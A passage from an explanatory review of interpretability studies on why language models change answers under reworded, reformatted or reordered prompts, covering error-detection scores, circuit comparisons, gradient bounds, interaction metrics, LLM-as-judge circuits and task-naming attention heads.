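4. Repeat this with other correctly answered prompts. The score is the share of them that produce the expected name, or the average probability of that name.

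A high score means that the variable from the new prompt still has its expected effect when inserted in other prompts, which suggests that the model solved the new prompt in its usual way.

The expected name depends on what value the variable should have on the new prompt, which Huang and colleagues infer from either the prompt or the model's answer. In IOI, inferring it from the prompt amounts to knowing the right answer, which a user could simply compare with the model's. Inferring it from the model's answer avoids this problem but should miss one type of error. If the model has computed "first" where the correct value is "second" and answered accordingly, the inserted variable will match the wrong answer and produce a high score.

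They compared the method with three others:

| Method | What gives the score | Needs examples of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | The probability the model gives to its own answer | No |
| Ordinary probe | A simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activity | Yes |
| Value probing | A classifier trained to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second"; the score is how certain it is | No |
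| Counterfactual simulation | How often the variable produces the expected answer in other prompts | No |

Huang and colleagues introduced value probing as an alternative to counterfactual simulation that takes less compute. It can flag a likely wrong answer before the model has written anything, while counterfactual simulation needs another model run for each prompt the variable is inserted into.

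### Results on ten kinds of change

Besides IOI, the tasks were judging whether a price lies between two bounds, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and following an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter. In the last task, the model sees a passage from one of the books and must not name its source. Each task had two kinds of prompt change. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the scores below are AUC-ROC values.

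On ordinary prompts, counterfactual simulation was best on only two of the five tasks, IOI (0.999) and countries (0.924), but it did better on changed prompts. The table shows eight of the ten changes, with the best of four versions of the confidence score.

| Change | Accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe, last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: reworded | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.816 |
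| IOI: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Countries: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Countries: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
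| Harry Potter: reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation also scored highest when the price questions contained typos, and it was the best method on eight of the ten changes. The exceptions were the longer Harry Potter passages and the MMLU questions whose options were labelled "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B, where an ordinary probe scored highest, at 0.784. On average, counterfactual simulation improved on earlier methods by 13.84 percentage points, from about 0.72 for confidence to about 0.86.

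This average compares single methods across all ten changes. If we instead pick the better of confidence and ordinary probes for each change, their average rises to about 0.80, which removes more than half of the gain. This comparison is harsh, because picking the better method requires labelled answers to the changed prompts, but it shows that simple methods often do well and that it is hard to know when they will.

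On the reworded IOI prompts, the most relevant case here, value probing scores 0.805, almost as high as counterfactual simulation. But its performance is erratic, and its score drops to 0.611 on Chinese names.

Counterfactual simulation does much worse on the rewording than on Chinese names, possibly because the reworded question is about who receives an object and doesn't mention repetition. The answer is the same, but the model could reach it through the meaning of the story without using the position variable, and that correct answer would then get a low score.

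The clearest evidence against relying on confidence comes from the country task, where the model's confidence was least informative when the change to the prompt hurt accuracy most. Huang and colleagues began the prompt with two example cities from one country, then asked about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, accuracy was 89%, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% (78% in the main results), and the AUC-ROC dropped to 0.739 for confidence but stayed at 0.931 for counterfactual simulation.

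### Does the causal variable explain the success?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal errors on unfamiliar prompts. Most of their results fit this claim, since an ordinary probe did better on the causal variable than on activity outside it for seven of the ten changes. Reworded IOI is an exception, where the probe scored 0.665 on the variable and 0.749 on other activity. The gain in that case came from testing what the variable does in other prompts, because locating the variable was not enough.

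A variable can also have a strong causal effect and still predict errors poorly. Up to a point, sets of directions that did better on the patching test also detected wrong answers better. But some directions in early layers passed the test almost perfectly and detected errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. An accurate description of a step helps detect errors only if that step is the one that fails.

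A useful signal also doesn't have to be causal, as Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, based on the attention patterns of small transformers trained on parentheses.

### What the scores leave open

Huang and colleagues selected ten changes that noticeably lowered accuracy, which gave them enough errors to study. Most rewordings do little harm, so the ten are not a fair sample, and the results don't show how many false alarms these milder rewordings would cause.

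These scores could produce many false warnings. A score with an AUC-ROC of 0.82 could catch about 75% of wrong answers while also flagging about 25% of right ones. At those rates, 1,000 answers to the reworded IOI prompts, where 29% of answers are wrong, would produce about 218 correct warnings and 178 false ones. If a milder rewording led to 5% wrong answers, 1,000 answers would produce about 38 correct warnings and 238 false ones.

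A model that answers a reworded prompt incorrectly may have gotten the original wrong too. Llama gets 98% of ordinary IOI prompts right, so rewording probably causes nearly all of its errors on the reworded ones. But it already gets 35% of MMLU questions wrong, and a score that flags those questions may not detect any effect of wording. The study did not compare different wordings of the same question, which would have shown which errors came from rewording.

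The method also weakens when researchers know little about the mechanism, as with MMLU. Its questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only the multiple-choice format. The causal variable therefore describes how the model selects an option, and cannot be used to detect that the model has the law wrong. The evidence also comes from only a few models. Besides Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues tried counterfactual simulation on only two models, with 8 and 13 billion parameters, and only on ordinary prompts in the country task. They skipped a 70-billion-parameter model because of the cost.

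Some of their observations could support a forecast. On the price task, Llama seems to answer "no" without checking the upper bound when an item costs less than the lower bound. If so, rewriting the upper bound in an unusual format should have little effect on answers about these items and more effect on answers about items above the lower bound. A researcher could test this without measuring the model's internal activity on the new prompts.

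### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses whole circuits and asks a broader question. If a model relies on different edges for different versions of a task, will it also perform unevenly on them? Sun replaces the usual circuit, in which each edge is either in or out, with a *soft circuit* that gives every edge a score:

c(e) = average of [L(model without edge e) − L(model)]

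*L* measures performance on the task. To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks all the edges by score in each version and computes the rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. If four edges have scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in one version and 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05 in the other, only the top two swap places and the correlation is 0.8. A model is *circuit stable* if the average correlation between versions stays above a chosen level no matter how the researcher divides up the task.

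This avoids an arbitrary cut-off for which edges belong to the circuit, but the order of the unimportant edges affects the correlation as much as the order of the important ones. Gemma-2-2B, the first model Sun tested, has more than 79,000 edges. Most of them probably matter very little, and their order may be largely noise.

The first task was addition of two numbers with one to eight digits each. Sun computed a soft circuit for each of the 64 combinations of lengths and grouped combinations whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, which gave roughly five groups. Sums with the longer number first fell into a different group from sums with the longer number second, although the order doesn't affect the total. Sun took this as a sign that the model treats the two orders differently and expected a gap in accuracy. The model was indeed more accurate with the longer number first, in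 some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

Here a difference between circuits coincided with a difference in accuracy under reordering. But the circuits did not indicate which order would be less accurate or by how much, and computing them required running the model on both orders. Inferring a difference in accuracy from a difference in circuits is also unreliable in general, since GPT-2 small has different IOI circuits for the two name orders but is almost equally accurate on both.

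The second task, evaluating expressions such as "not (True)" with the 1.5-billion-parameter model phi-1.5, exposes a deeper problem. Sun compared expressions with and without parentheses:

| Operators in the expression | Circuits with and without parentheses | Effect of adding parentheses on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "not" only | Differ | Falls by 40% |
| "not" and "and" | Differ | Little change |
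| "not", "and" and "or" | Differ | Little change |

The circuits differ in all three rows, but accuracy collapses only in the first. Sun's explanation is that parentheses never change the result of an expression with only "not", so a good model should use the same circuit with or without them. With the other operators, parentheses can change the order of evaluation, so different circuits are appropriate. This is reasonable, but it means that the prediction depends on comparing the circuits with what logic requires, which somebody has to know. For an ordinary rewording, the requirement is simply that the answer stay the same. Even then, a model may reach that answer in two different ways that both work, as in the IOI example.

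In a third test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking them to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability. Sun calls this evidence preliminary. Each version of the task was a random fifth of one dataset, so the test measured how much circuits vary between samples, not how they respond to rewording. Sun also did not check whether circuit stability predicts accuracy better than a simple measure such as confidence.

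### A bound from the gradient

Some measures of prompt sensitivity use a model's internal activity, or its responses to altered inputs, without identifying a mechanism. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu treat the model as a smooth function from an internal state *h* to the log probability of the next token *y*. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the states for two wordings of a prompt. For small differences, the change in log probability is approximately the slope at *h*₀ multiplied by the distance moved:

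log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here *g* is the gradient at *h*₀. A product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, a fact known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

again approximately. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 20 apart, the log probability can change by at most 2, which means that the probability can grow or shrink by a factor of up to 7.4.

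Liu and Chu tested this on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that the states for two wordings of a question moved apart from layer to layer. They had expected a model that understood the wordings as the same question to bring the states together, as an image classifier does with pictures of the same kind of object. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states grew from almost zero to about 70. The gradient shrank in later layers, but not by enough to keep the bound low.

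The bound explains why a model *can* be sensitive, but only roughly indicates whether it will be. It assumes that the state moves in exactly the direction that affects the answer most. If the state instead moved in a random direction in a space of 3,000 dimensions, the two directions would be nearly perpendicular, and the bound would typically be about 50 times the actual change. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the straight-line approximation may introduce errors. A distance of 70 may be too large for it, in which case the true change could exceed the bound.

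They compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often a model is right under one of two templates but wrong under the other. If a model answers a question correctly under nine of 12 templates, this happens for 27 of the 66 pairs of templates, giving a score of 0.41. Within each of four model series, models with a higher average bound also had higher sensitivity scores. Each series contains only two or three models, and the comparison uses averages for whole models, so it doesn't show that the bound can identify which rewordings change an answer.

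Typos usually moved the state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues also measured larger accuracy losses from typos than from paraphrases. The evidence on reordering is less clear. Heavier changes to token order moved the state further than light ones, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent on whether reordering moves it further than replacing words with synonyms.

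Liu and Chu also tried to show that the distance causes the sensitivity by replacing one wording's state with the other's at a chosen layer and letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the model, and to 0.73 three quarters of the way through. Some reduction is almost guaranteed, because giving the model the other prompt's state makes its output more like that prompt's output. The test therefore shows little about why the states differed.

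They also found that in nine of the 11 models, the prompt template accounted for more of the variation in a token's logit than the question did. This suggests that the template-specific parts that patching misses have large effects. But those effects may not change the answer, because a template that raises the logits of all four option letters equally leaves the same option with the highest logit.

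For a single prompt, the bound saves no work, because calculating it requires running the model on the new wording, and that run also gives the actual probability. The gradient on the original prompt is available before that run and could contribute to a forecast, but Liu and Chu do not test it on its own.

### Changes in how words combine

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure how a model combines the words of a question by masking different sets of them. An *interaction* is the extra effect that a set of words has together. For two words *a* and *b*, it is

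I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

where *v* is the model's score for the right answer when only the listed words are visible. If the score is 3 with both words, 0.5 with only *a*, 1 with only *b* and 0 with neither, the interaction is 1.5. Larger sets follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting, and all the interactions in a question add up to the model's score.

In one example, the model is asked which of four animals does not lay eggs, and changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template flips its choice from right to wrong. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changes, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" falls from 0.52 to −0.06. These scores give more detail about what changed than the answer alone, and they suggest that the model stopped connecting the negation with the right option. They do not show which heads were responsible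 or why capital letters affected them.

The sensitivity metric, IPS, averages the relative change in all interactions above a minimum size. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. Across 50 open models it ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, and models with higher values gave less consistent answers. IPS was lower in four situations:

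- in models fine-tuned to follow instructions than in their base versions
- in larger models of the same series
- in dense models than in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts
- in prompts with worked examples, where the first example usually helped most

The same four patterns appeared on open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions. They are useful rules of thumb that a user can apply without knowing anything about a model's circuits.

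IPS is less promising for predicting individual answers. Most of the larger interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability, but it also means that a change in the interactions is a poor predictor of a change in the answer.

Some of the instability may come from the arithmetic. Calculating an interaction among ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so small shifts in each score can add up to a large one. This could help explain why interactions among many words were the least stable. The calculation also requires many more runs than testing the reworded prompt directly, which takes one. The question about eggs has 13 words that can be masked, so it needs 8,192 runs for each template.

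None of these studies compares the gradient bound or IPS with a circuit on the same prompts. Liu and Chu check their measure against the model's answers, as do Qin and colleagues. Huang and colleagues compare causal variables only with confidence and probes. It is therefore unknown whether a circuit would add anything to either measure.

### Forecasting from activity on the original prompt

All the scores above require activity or outputs from the changed prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a true forecasting test, which forbids using either to make predictions. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses.

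In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function with the parameters "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which does not affect what the code does, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.

A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the original exchange and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. In some runs, Claude could also use one of three tools that describe the target model's internal activity on the original exchange. Two of the tools describe it in ordinary language, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks it into labelled features.

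None of the tools improved the forecasts for either target model, Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the forecaster instead did not change this. Karvonen and colleagues also ran Claude Fable 5 for a night to optimise how the forecaster used each tool, without success. The tools usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but both were generally visible in the text already. The forecaster needed the link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the output of one of the language tools included such a link in only 0.6% of cases.

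The test did not include circuit analysis, which aims to supply this kind of causal link. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and other interventions because a forecaster who could change the model's activity might reproduce the effect of the edit instead of predicting it. They also filtered out behaviour that shifted with minor changes of phrasing for no apparent reason, which is a large part of what people mean by prompt sensitivity. The results were similar without the filters.

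Training worked better than the tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including at predicting the effect of removing a hint about the answer, a kind of edit absent from their training. A circuit would also have to outperform a model trained this way. This comparison would be easy to set up, because a forecaster could be given a description of a circuit found earlier on other prompts. The description would not reveal the result of a new edit or break the rule against interventions.

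## Explanations traced after a model proved sensitive

Researchers who study prompt sensitivity often start with a model that already gives inconsistent answers and look inside it for the cause. They risk adjusting an explanation until it fits a failure they already know about. Three studies from 2026 took this approach to changes of output format, instructions compared with worked examples, and small edits to arithmetic problems. All three also intervened on the model's activity, which tests an explanation more strictly than checking whether it fits the known failure.

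### One judgement, two output formats

When a language model grades text, its grade can depend on the answer format. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the model forms a single judgement in its middle and later layers, and that the inconsistency arises when separate parts of the model convert this judgement into a number or a word.

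They studied five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The five tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), how similar two sentences are, how helpful a reply is, and how positive a review is. They separated the two stages as follows:

1. Pair texts that deserve opposite verdicts, and put both into the same template asking for a rating from 1 to 5.
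2. Score each edge with a version of edge attribution patching that tracks token positions. The score estimates the edge's effect on the expected rating, which is the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities.
3. Repeat this with a template that asks for a word, such as "Yes" or "No".
4. Call the components that appear in both circuits the *latent evaluator*, and those that appear in only one of them *task formatters*.

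For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, this gave three attention heads in the evaluator, nine heads that served only the rating format, and five heads that served only the yes/no format. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, 200 or fewer edges recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating between good and bad texts. Gemma-3-12B's circuits for helpfulness and reviews, two of the four exceptions, recovered almost none of it.

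Two circuits for the same texts would share any components that process the text without judging it, so the overlap alone does not show that the shared components act as an "evaluator", and that claim depends on the interventions.

### Removing and steering the evaluator

If the shared components judge text, removing them should ruin the model's grading but leave its knowledge mostly intact. Feldhus and colleagues set these components to zero and gave the models factual questions, then repeated the test with equally large random sets of components. Across four models, removing the shared components did less damage than removing a random set on every test but one. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% when the shared components were removed, and to about 20% when a random set was removed.

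In Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, removing the evaluator lowered accuracy on the clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while removing a random set of components lowered it to 56%. Removing only the evaluator's three attention heads lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points on three sets of multiple-choice questions, while removing three random heads had almost no effect. Removing the evaluator's heads made no difference when the model completed factual sentences, so they may help it choose between listed answers rather than recall facts.

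The evidence for a separate judging system is weaker than the comparison with random sets suggests. Without its evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B completed only 4.7% of factual sentences correctly, down from 44.7%, so the ablation also badly damaged its factual recall. Random sets are also a weak control because they can include very early layers, which everything later depends on. The test that showed grading collapse used a different ablation, which replaced activity on the evaluator's edges with activity from a text that deserved the opposite verdict. That should change the grade on any edges that carry information about the text.

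Feldhus and colleagues next tested steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activity while it runs. Their vector was twice the average difference in the evaluator's activity between good and bad texts on one task, and they added it while the evaluator did another task. A vector from the grammar task raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating for entailment from 2.75 to 4.94. Steering between tasks worked in all five models, while random vectors of the same size lowered Gemma-3-12B's ratings.

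This establishes that the rating tasks share a direction that raises ratings. The direction could represent "this text is good" or "write a high number". Steering one format with a vector from the other can help distinguish these, but it mostly failed. On sentence similarity, a vector from yes/no prompts left the average rating almost unchanged in two models, lowered it in two, and raised it from 3.04 to 3.47 in Llama-3.1-8B. Feldhus and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the formatters do separate work. The result fits a format-specific signal at least as well, because the formatters come after the evaluator. If the evaluator produced the same judgement in both formats, the vector from yes/no prompts should have raised the ratings too.

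### Moving a judgement between formats

Feldhus and colleagues then copied all the evaluator's activity from a prompt where the model gave a high rating into a yes/no prompt it would normally answer with "No". They reasoned that the answer should become "Yes" if the evaluator carries the judgement, and stay "No" if later parts produce it. For entailment, the labels were "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". The table shows how often the answer became positive. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

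| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 91.7%* | 0% |
| Entailment | 99.1% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Similarity | 100% | – | 50.0% | 5.1% | 96.8% |
| Reviews | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 31.2% | 1.1% |
| Helpfulness | 100% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 41.2% | 5.3%* |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are good evidence for the two-stage account. The model answered "Yes" and never "5", so something after the evaluator must have converted the signal into the new format. However, the copied activity came from a prompt about a better text, so it may have carried information about that text as well as an evaluation of it.

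In the other four models, only two of 19 combinations exceeded 50%. By the original reasoning, most of these results count against the account. Feldhus and colleagues explained them afterwards by saying that some formatters divide the signal among competing labels, and that formatters in larger models accept less of the patched signal. To support the first point, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final scoring step to activity from earlier in the network to show which words it favours. In Gemma-3-27B, the late components for entailment spread their support over three labels, while those for similarity concentrated on one. Yet Qwen2.5-7B switched for nearly every entailment pair, and Gemma-3-27B hardly ever switched for grammar or reviews, which have only two answers. If a switch is taken as evidence of a shared judgement and no switch as evidence of a selective formatter,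 this experiment cannot refute the account.

They derived and tested one further forecast. A rating prompt has five competing answers, so copying a positive verdict from a yes/no prompt into it should raise the expected rating without changing the rating the model gives. The expected rating rose for most pairs in roughly three quarters of the 24 combinations of model and task. In all but two combinations, fewer than 7% of ratings changed to 4 or 5. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B on helpfulness (58.1%) and Gemma-3-12B on similarity (37.9%). This is weak confirmation, because a patch that did nothing would also leave the ratings unchanged. The average expected rating rose by more than 0.1 points in only eight combinations, and it fell by 0.64 for grammar in Qwen2.5-7B.

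The account can also be used to forecast results for untried output formats. If the model reduces its judgement of a text to one number, and each format only converts that number, then every format should rank texts in the same order. Suppose the model's internal judgements of three texts are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and it answers "Yes" above 0.6. Only the third text gets a "Yes". The threshold for "pass" or "fail" may be different, but if the second text passes, the third must pass too. A researcher could read the judgements from ordinary rating prompts, use a few texts to locate the new threshold, and forecast the verdicts on the rest. The account would also explain the sentences about the lake, since 3 out of 5 and "No" can both express a middling judgement.

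Feldhus and colleagues read a model's judgement from a single direction in one attention head. This reading's correlation with human ratings was 0.78 to 0.89 for similarity and reviews, but only 0.30 to 0.54 for helpfulness. The method could be used to test whether the reading stays the same when the format changes and whether it predicts verdicts in a new format, but they do not report either.

Any forecast based on circuit analysis should be compared with simpler methods. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) covers a different sensitivity, in which a model comparing two answers changes its verdict when their order is swapped. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of four models predicted these changes with an AUC-ROC of 0.62 to 0.85, without needing an account of how the models compare answers. On a second benchmark, the classifiers scored 0.69 to 0.85 without retraining.

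### Rewording the grading prompt

Feldhus and colleagues also checked whether their circuits depended on the wording of the template, by testing two rewordings of the rating prompts on two models. The first changed the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The second rephrased the question further and renamed the labels in front of the text, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table shows the edge overlap with the original circuit, using the top 100 edges, and, for comparison, the overlap between circuits from two halves of the original data.

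| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

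On average, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did, and renaming the labels changed it considerably more. The comparison probably understates the effect of rewording a little. Resampling compares two small halves of a dataset that contain different texts, so their circuits would differ even if wording had no effect. The reworded prompts presumably contained the same texts as the originals, which removes that source of noise.

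The effect of labels such as "Sentence:" is surprising because they look like the least important words in the prompt, but it fits the earlier finding that circuits can differ by template. One could predict from this effect that renaming the labels will change more verdicts than rewording the instruction. But Feldhus and colleagues compared only the circuits, not the verdicts, and edge overlap has predicted answers poorly in other tasks.

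### Instructions and worked examples

A user can ask for a capital city with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Accuracy often differs between the two styles and between wordings of the same instruction. On an antonym task, the best prompt for Llama-3.1-8B was about four times as accurate as the worst. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this variation to attention heads whose output names the task.

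They found these heads with the logit lens. For "The capital city of Japan is", one head's output favours words such as "cities" and "towns" rather than "Tokyo". The same head favours "companies" when the question is who makes a product. Yang and colleagues call such heads *lexical task heads*. A head qualified if its ten most favoured tokens included a word from a prepared list for the task on at least 10% of prompts in a given style. This rule is lenient and the lists involve some judgement, but the heads identified were similar when three other language models wrote the lists.

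The study covered 17 simple tasks and 13 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where on average 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. By contrast, earlier researchers had found that another set of heads, which also represents the task, differs between the two prompt styles.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the shared heads do the same job in both styles. They averaged each head's output over many prompts, scaled the average, and patched it into a prompt such as "Japan:" that does not specify a task. The model began to give capitals, and the effect was similar whether the activity came from instructions or examples. Activity from a related task, naming the country's currency, did not have this effect. The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

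To explain failures, Yang and colleagues propose that some prompts activate these heads too weakly. Other heads, which retrieve the answer itself, then lack guidance about what to retrieve. Asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the model may name the film *The Blues Brothers* instead of Dodge. Three kinds of evidence support this:

- **Success and failure.** Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical heads, and activated them more strongly. The selection may exaggerate this difference, because the researchers identified the heads on prompts with correct answers.
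- **Number of examples.** In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active lexical heads rose with accuracy as they added examples to the prompt. But more examples could raise both without one causing the other.
- **Amplification.** Patching in scaled-up activity from successful prompts corrected some of the failed ones. More of the retrieval heads then favoured the right answer.

The amplification result is causal evidence that strong enough activity in these heads can produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that weak activity causes the failures. Strong enough activity can also override a prompt that the model had interpreted correctly. When Yang and colleagues amplified the heads for "Python" while the model was completing JavaScript code, it switched to Python 90% of the time, and with still more amplification it just repeated the word "Python". They do not report the reverse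 test, in which the heads' activity in a successful prompt is lowered to the level seen in a failed one to check whether the answer becomes wrong.

A second cause of failure is competition between tasks. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile is also a country, and the model answers "America". Prompts with the Hwasong-6 example activated the "company" heads less and the "country" heads more than prompts with an unambiguous example.

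Yang and colleagues then applied the idea to a different kind of task, where the model sees lists of two numbers and has to pick the even one:

| Prompts | First example | Second example | Even number chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | [2, 5] → 2 | [3, 4] → 4 | 94% |
| Ambiguous | [2, 5] → 2 | [4, 3] → 4 | 0% |

Swapping two numbers in one example reversed the model's behaviour. In the ambiguous version, "pick the first number" fits both examples, and the heads associated with "first" became more active. This is the closest any of these three studies comes to a successful forecast about a reordered prompt, but anyone could have made the forecast by reading the prompts, and choosing the first number isn't a mistake when both rules fit. The evidence from the heads is also less clear here, because the supposed "even" heads favour words such as "pair" and "two", which could equally describe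 a list of two numbers.

To make a forecast depend on the heads, a researcher could choose examples that people find equally ambiguous, measure how strongly each one activates the rival task's heads in one set of prompts, and forecast which will do the most harm in others. The strength of the lexical heads could also serve as a detection score for new wordings. The study includes neither test, and its account covers only tasks that can be named in a word or two.

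### Small edits to arithmetic problems

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) used 677 pairs of grade-school arithmetic problems, each with an original and an edited version. The edit changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the number format in the other 336, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". A pair counts as a flip if the model solved the original but failed the edited version. The table also shows how many of 60 flipped problems had the right answer restored by patching, and the share of flips that the best repair corrected.

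| Model | Flips, all pairs | Names changed | Number format changed | Restored by patching | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

These flip rates are very high for such minor edits. They also appear to be shares of all pairs, including those where the model got the original problem wrong. If so, Mistral-7B solved at least 63.1% of the original problems in the number-format group and at most 36.9% of the edited ones. Even the lowest flip rate in the table is higher than the share of correct answers that became wrong when Thakur and colleagues added extra whitespace.

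Scoring may account for some of the difference. The models had to write their final answer after a marker, and after a prompt containing "5 dollars", a model may be more likely to write "18 dollars" than "18". A scorer that expects a bare number would mark "18 dollars" wrong. Han and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy on the original problems or how many wrong answers the edits corrected, so the net loss in accuracy is unknown.

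To locate the failures, they ran each edited problem again and patched one layer at a time, replacing the activations at the changed tokens with those from the original problem. They counted an answer as restored if patching any single layer restored it. They concluded that Llama's failures are *localized*, passing through a narrow part of the network that a patch can interrupt, and that Mistral's are *distributed* over many layers. They call Qwen's *entangled*, because patching never helped and MLP layers seemed to matter more than attention.

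This contrast may partly reflect how well the patches fitted each model, rather than how the models fail. If two problems differ only in certain tokens, patching all of those tokens at the very start turns the edited problem back into the original, which should restore the right answer. Qwen's 0 out of 60 therefore suggests that the patches missed part of the difference, possibly because "$5" and "5 dollars" do not line up token for token.

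The ablation results also make Llama's failures look less localized. Han and colleagues set the attention or MLP output of one layer to zero and checked whether the right answer returned. In Llama, removing the MLP output of at least one layer restored the answer on 46 of 60 problems, and on average about five different layers worked for each problem. The results for attention were similar, with an average of nearly six layers. If so many ablations undo a flip, the model may have been close to a tie between two answers. Applying the same ablations to problems that did not flip would show how often ablation alone changes an answer.

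Finding a component that contributes to an error may not explain why the error depends on wording. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B had to count a repeated token that occurred ten times. The original instruction produced 14, two other wordings produced 8, and two produced the right answer. The researchers had found a late MLP layer that helps write the wrong number. But the state entering that layer already pointed to 10, and the layer pushed in the same direction, under both the original wording, which failed, and a "how many" wording, which succeeded. They concluded that the trigger lies earlier in the network, and reported the wordings separately instead of claiming a single mechanism.

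Han and colleagues also used the logit lens to find where the model's processing of the two versions begins to diverge. On average, the favoured next token began to differ at an earlier layer in flipped pairs than in unflipped pairs, for example layer 9.1 rather than 11.6 in Mistral. They also measured how often the difference grew from one layer to the next. Both measures were poor at identifying individual flips, with an AUC-ROC of 0.54 to 0.61 for the first and 0.56 to 0.68 for the second, and both require running the model on the edited problem. The researchers looked only at the position of the answer token, so they could have missed errors that began earlier in the written solution.

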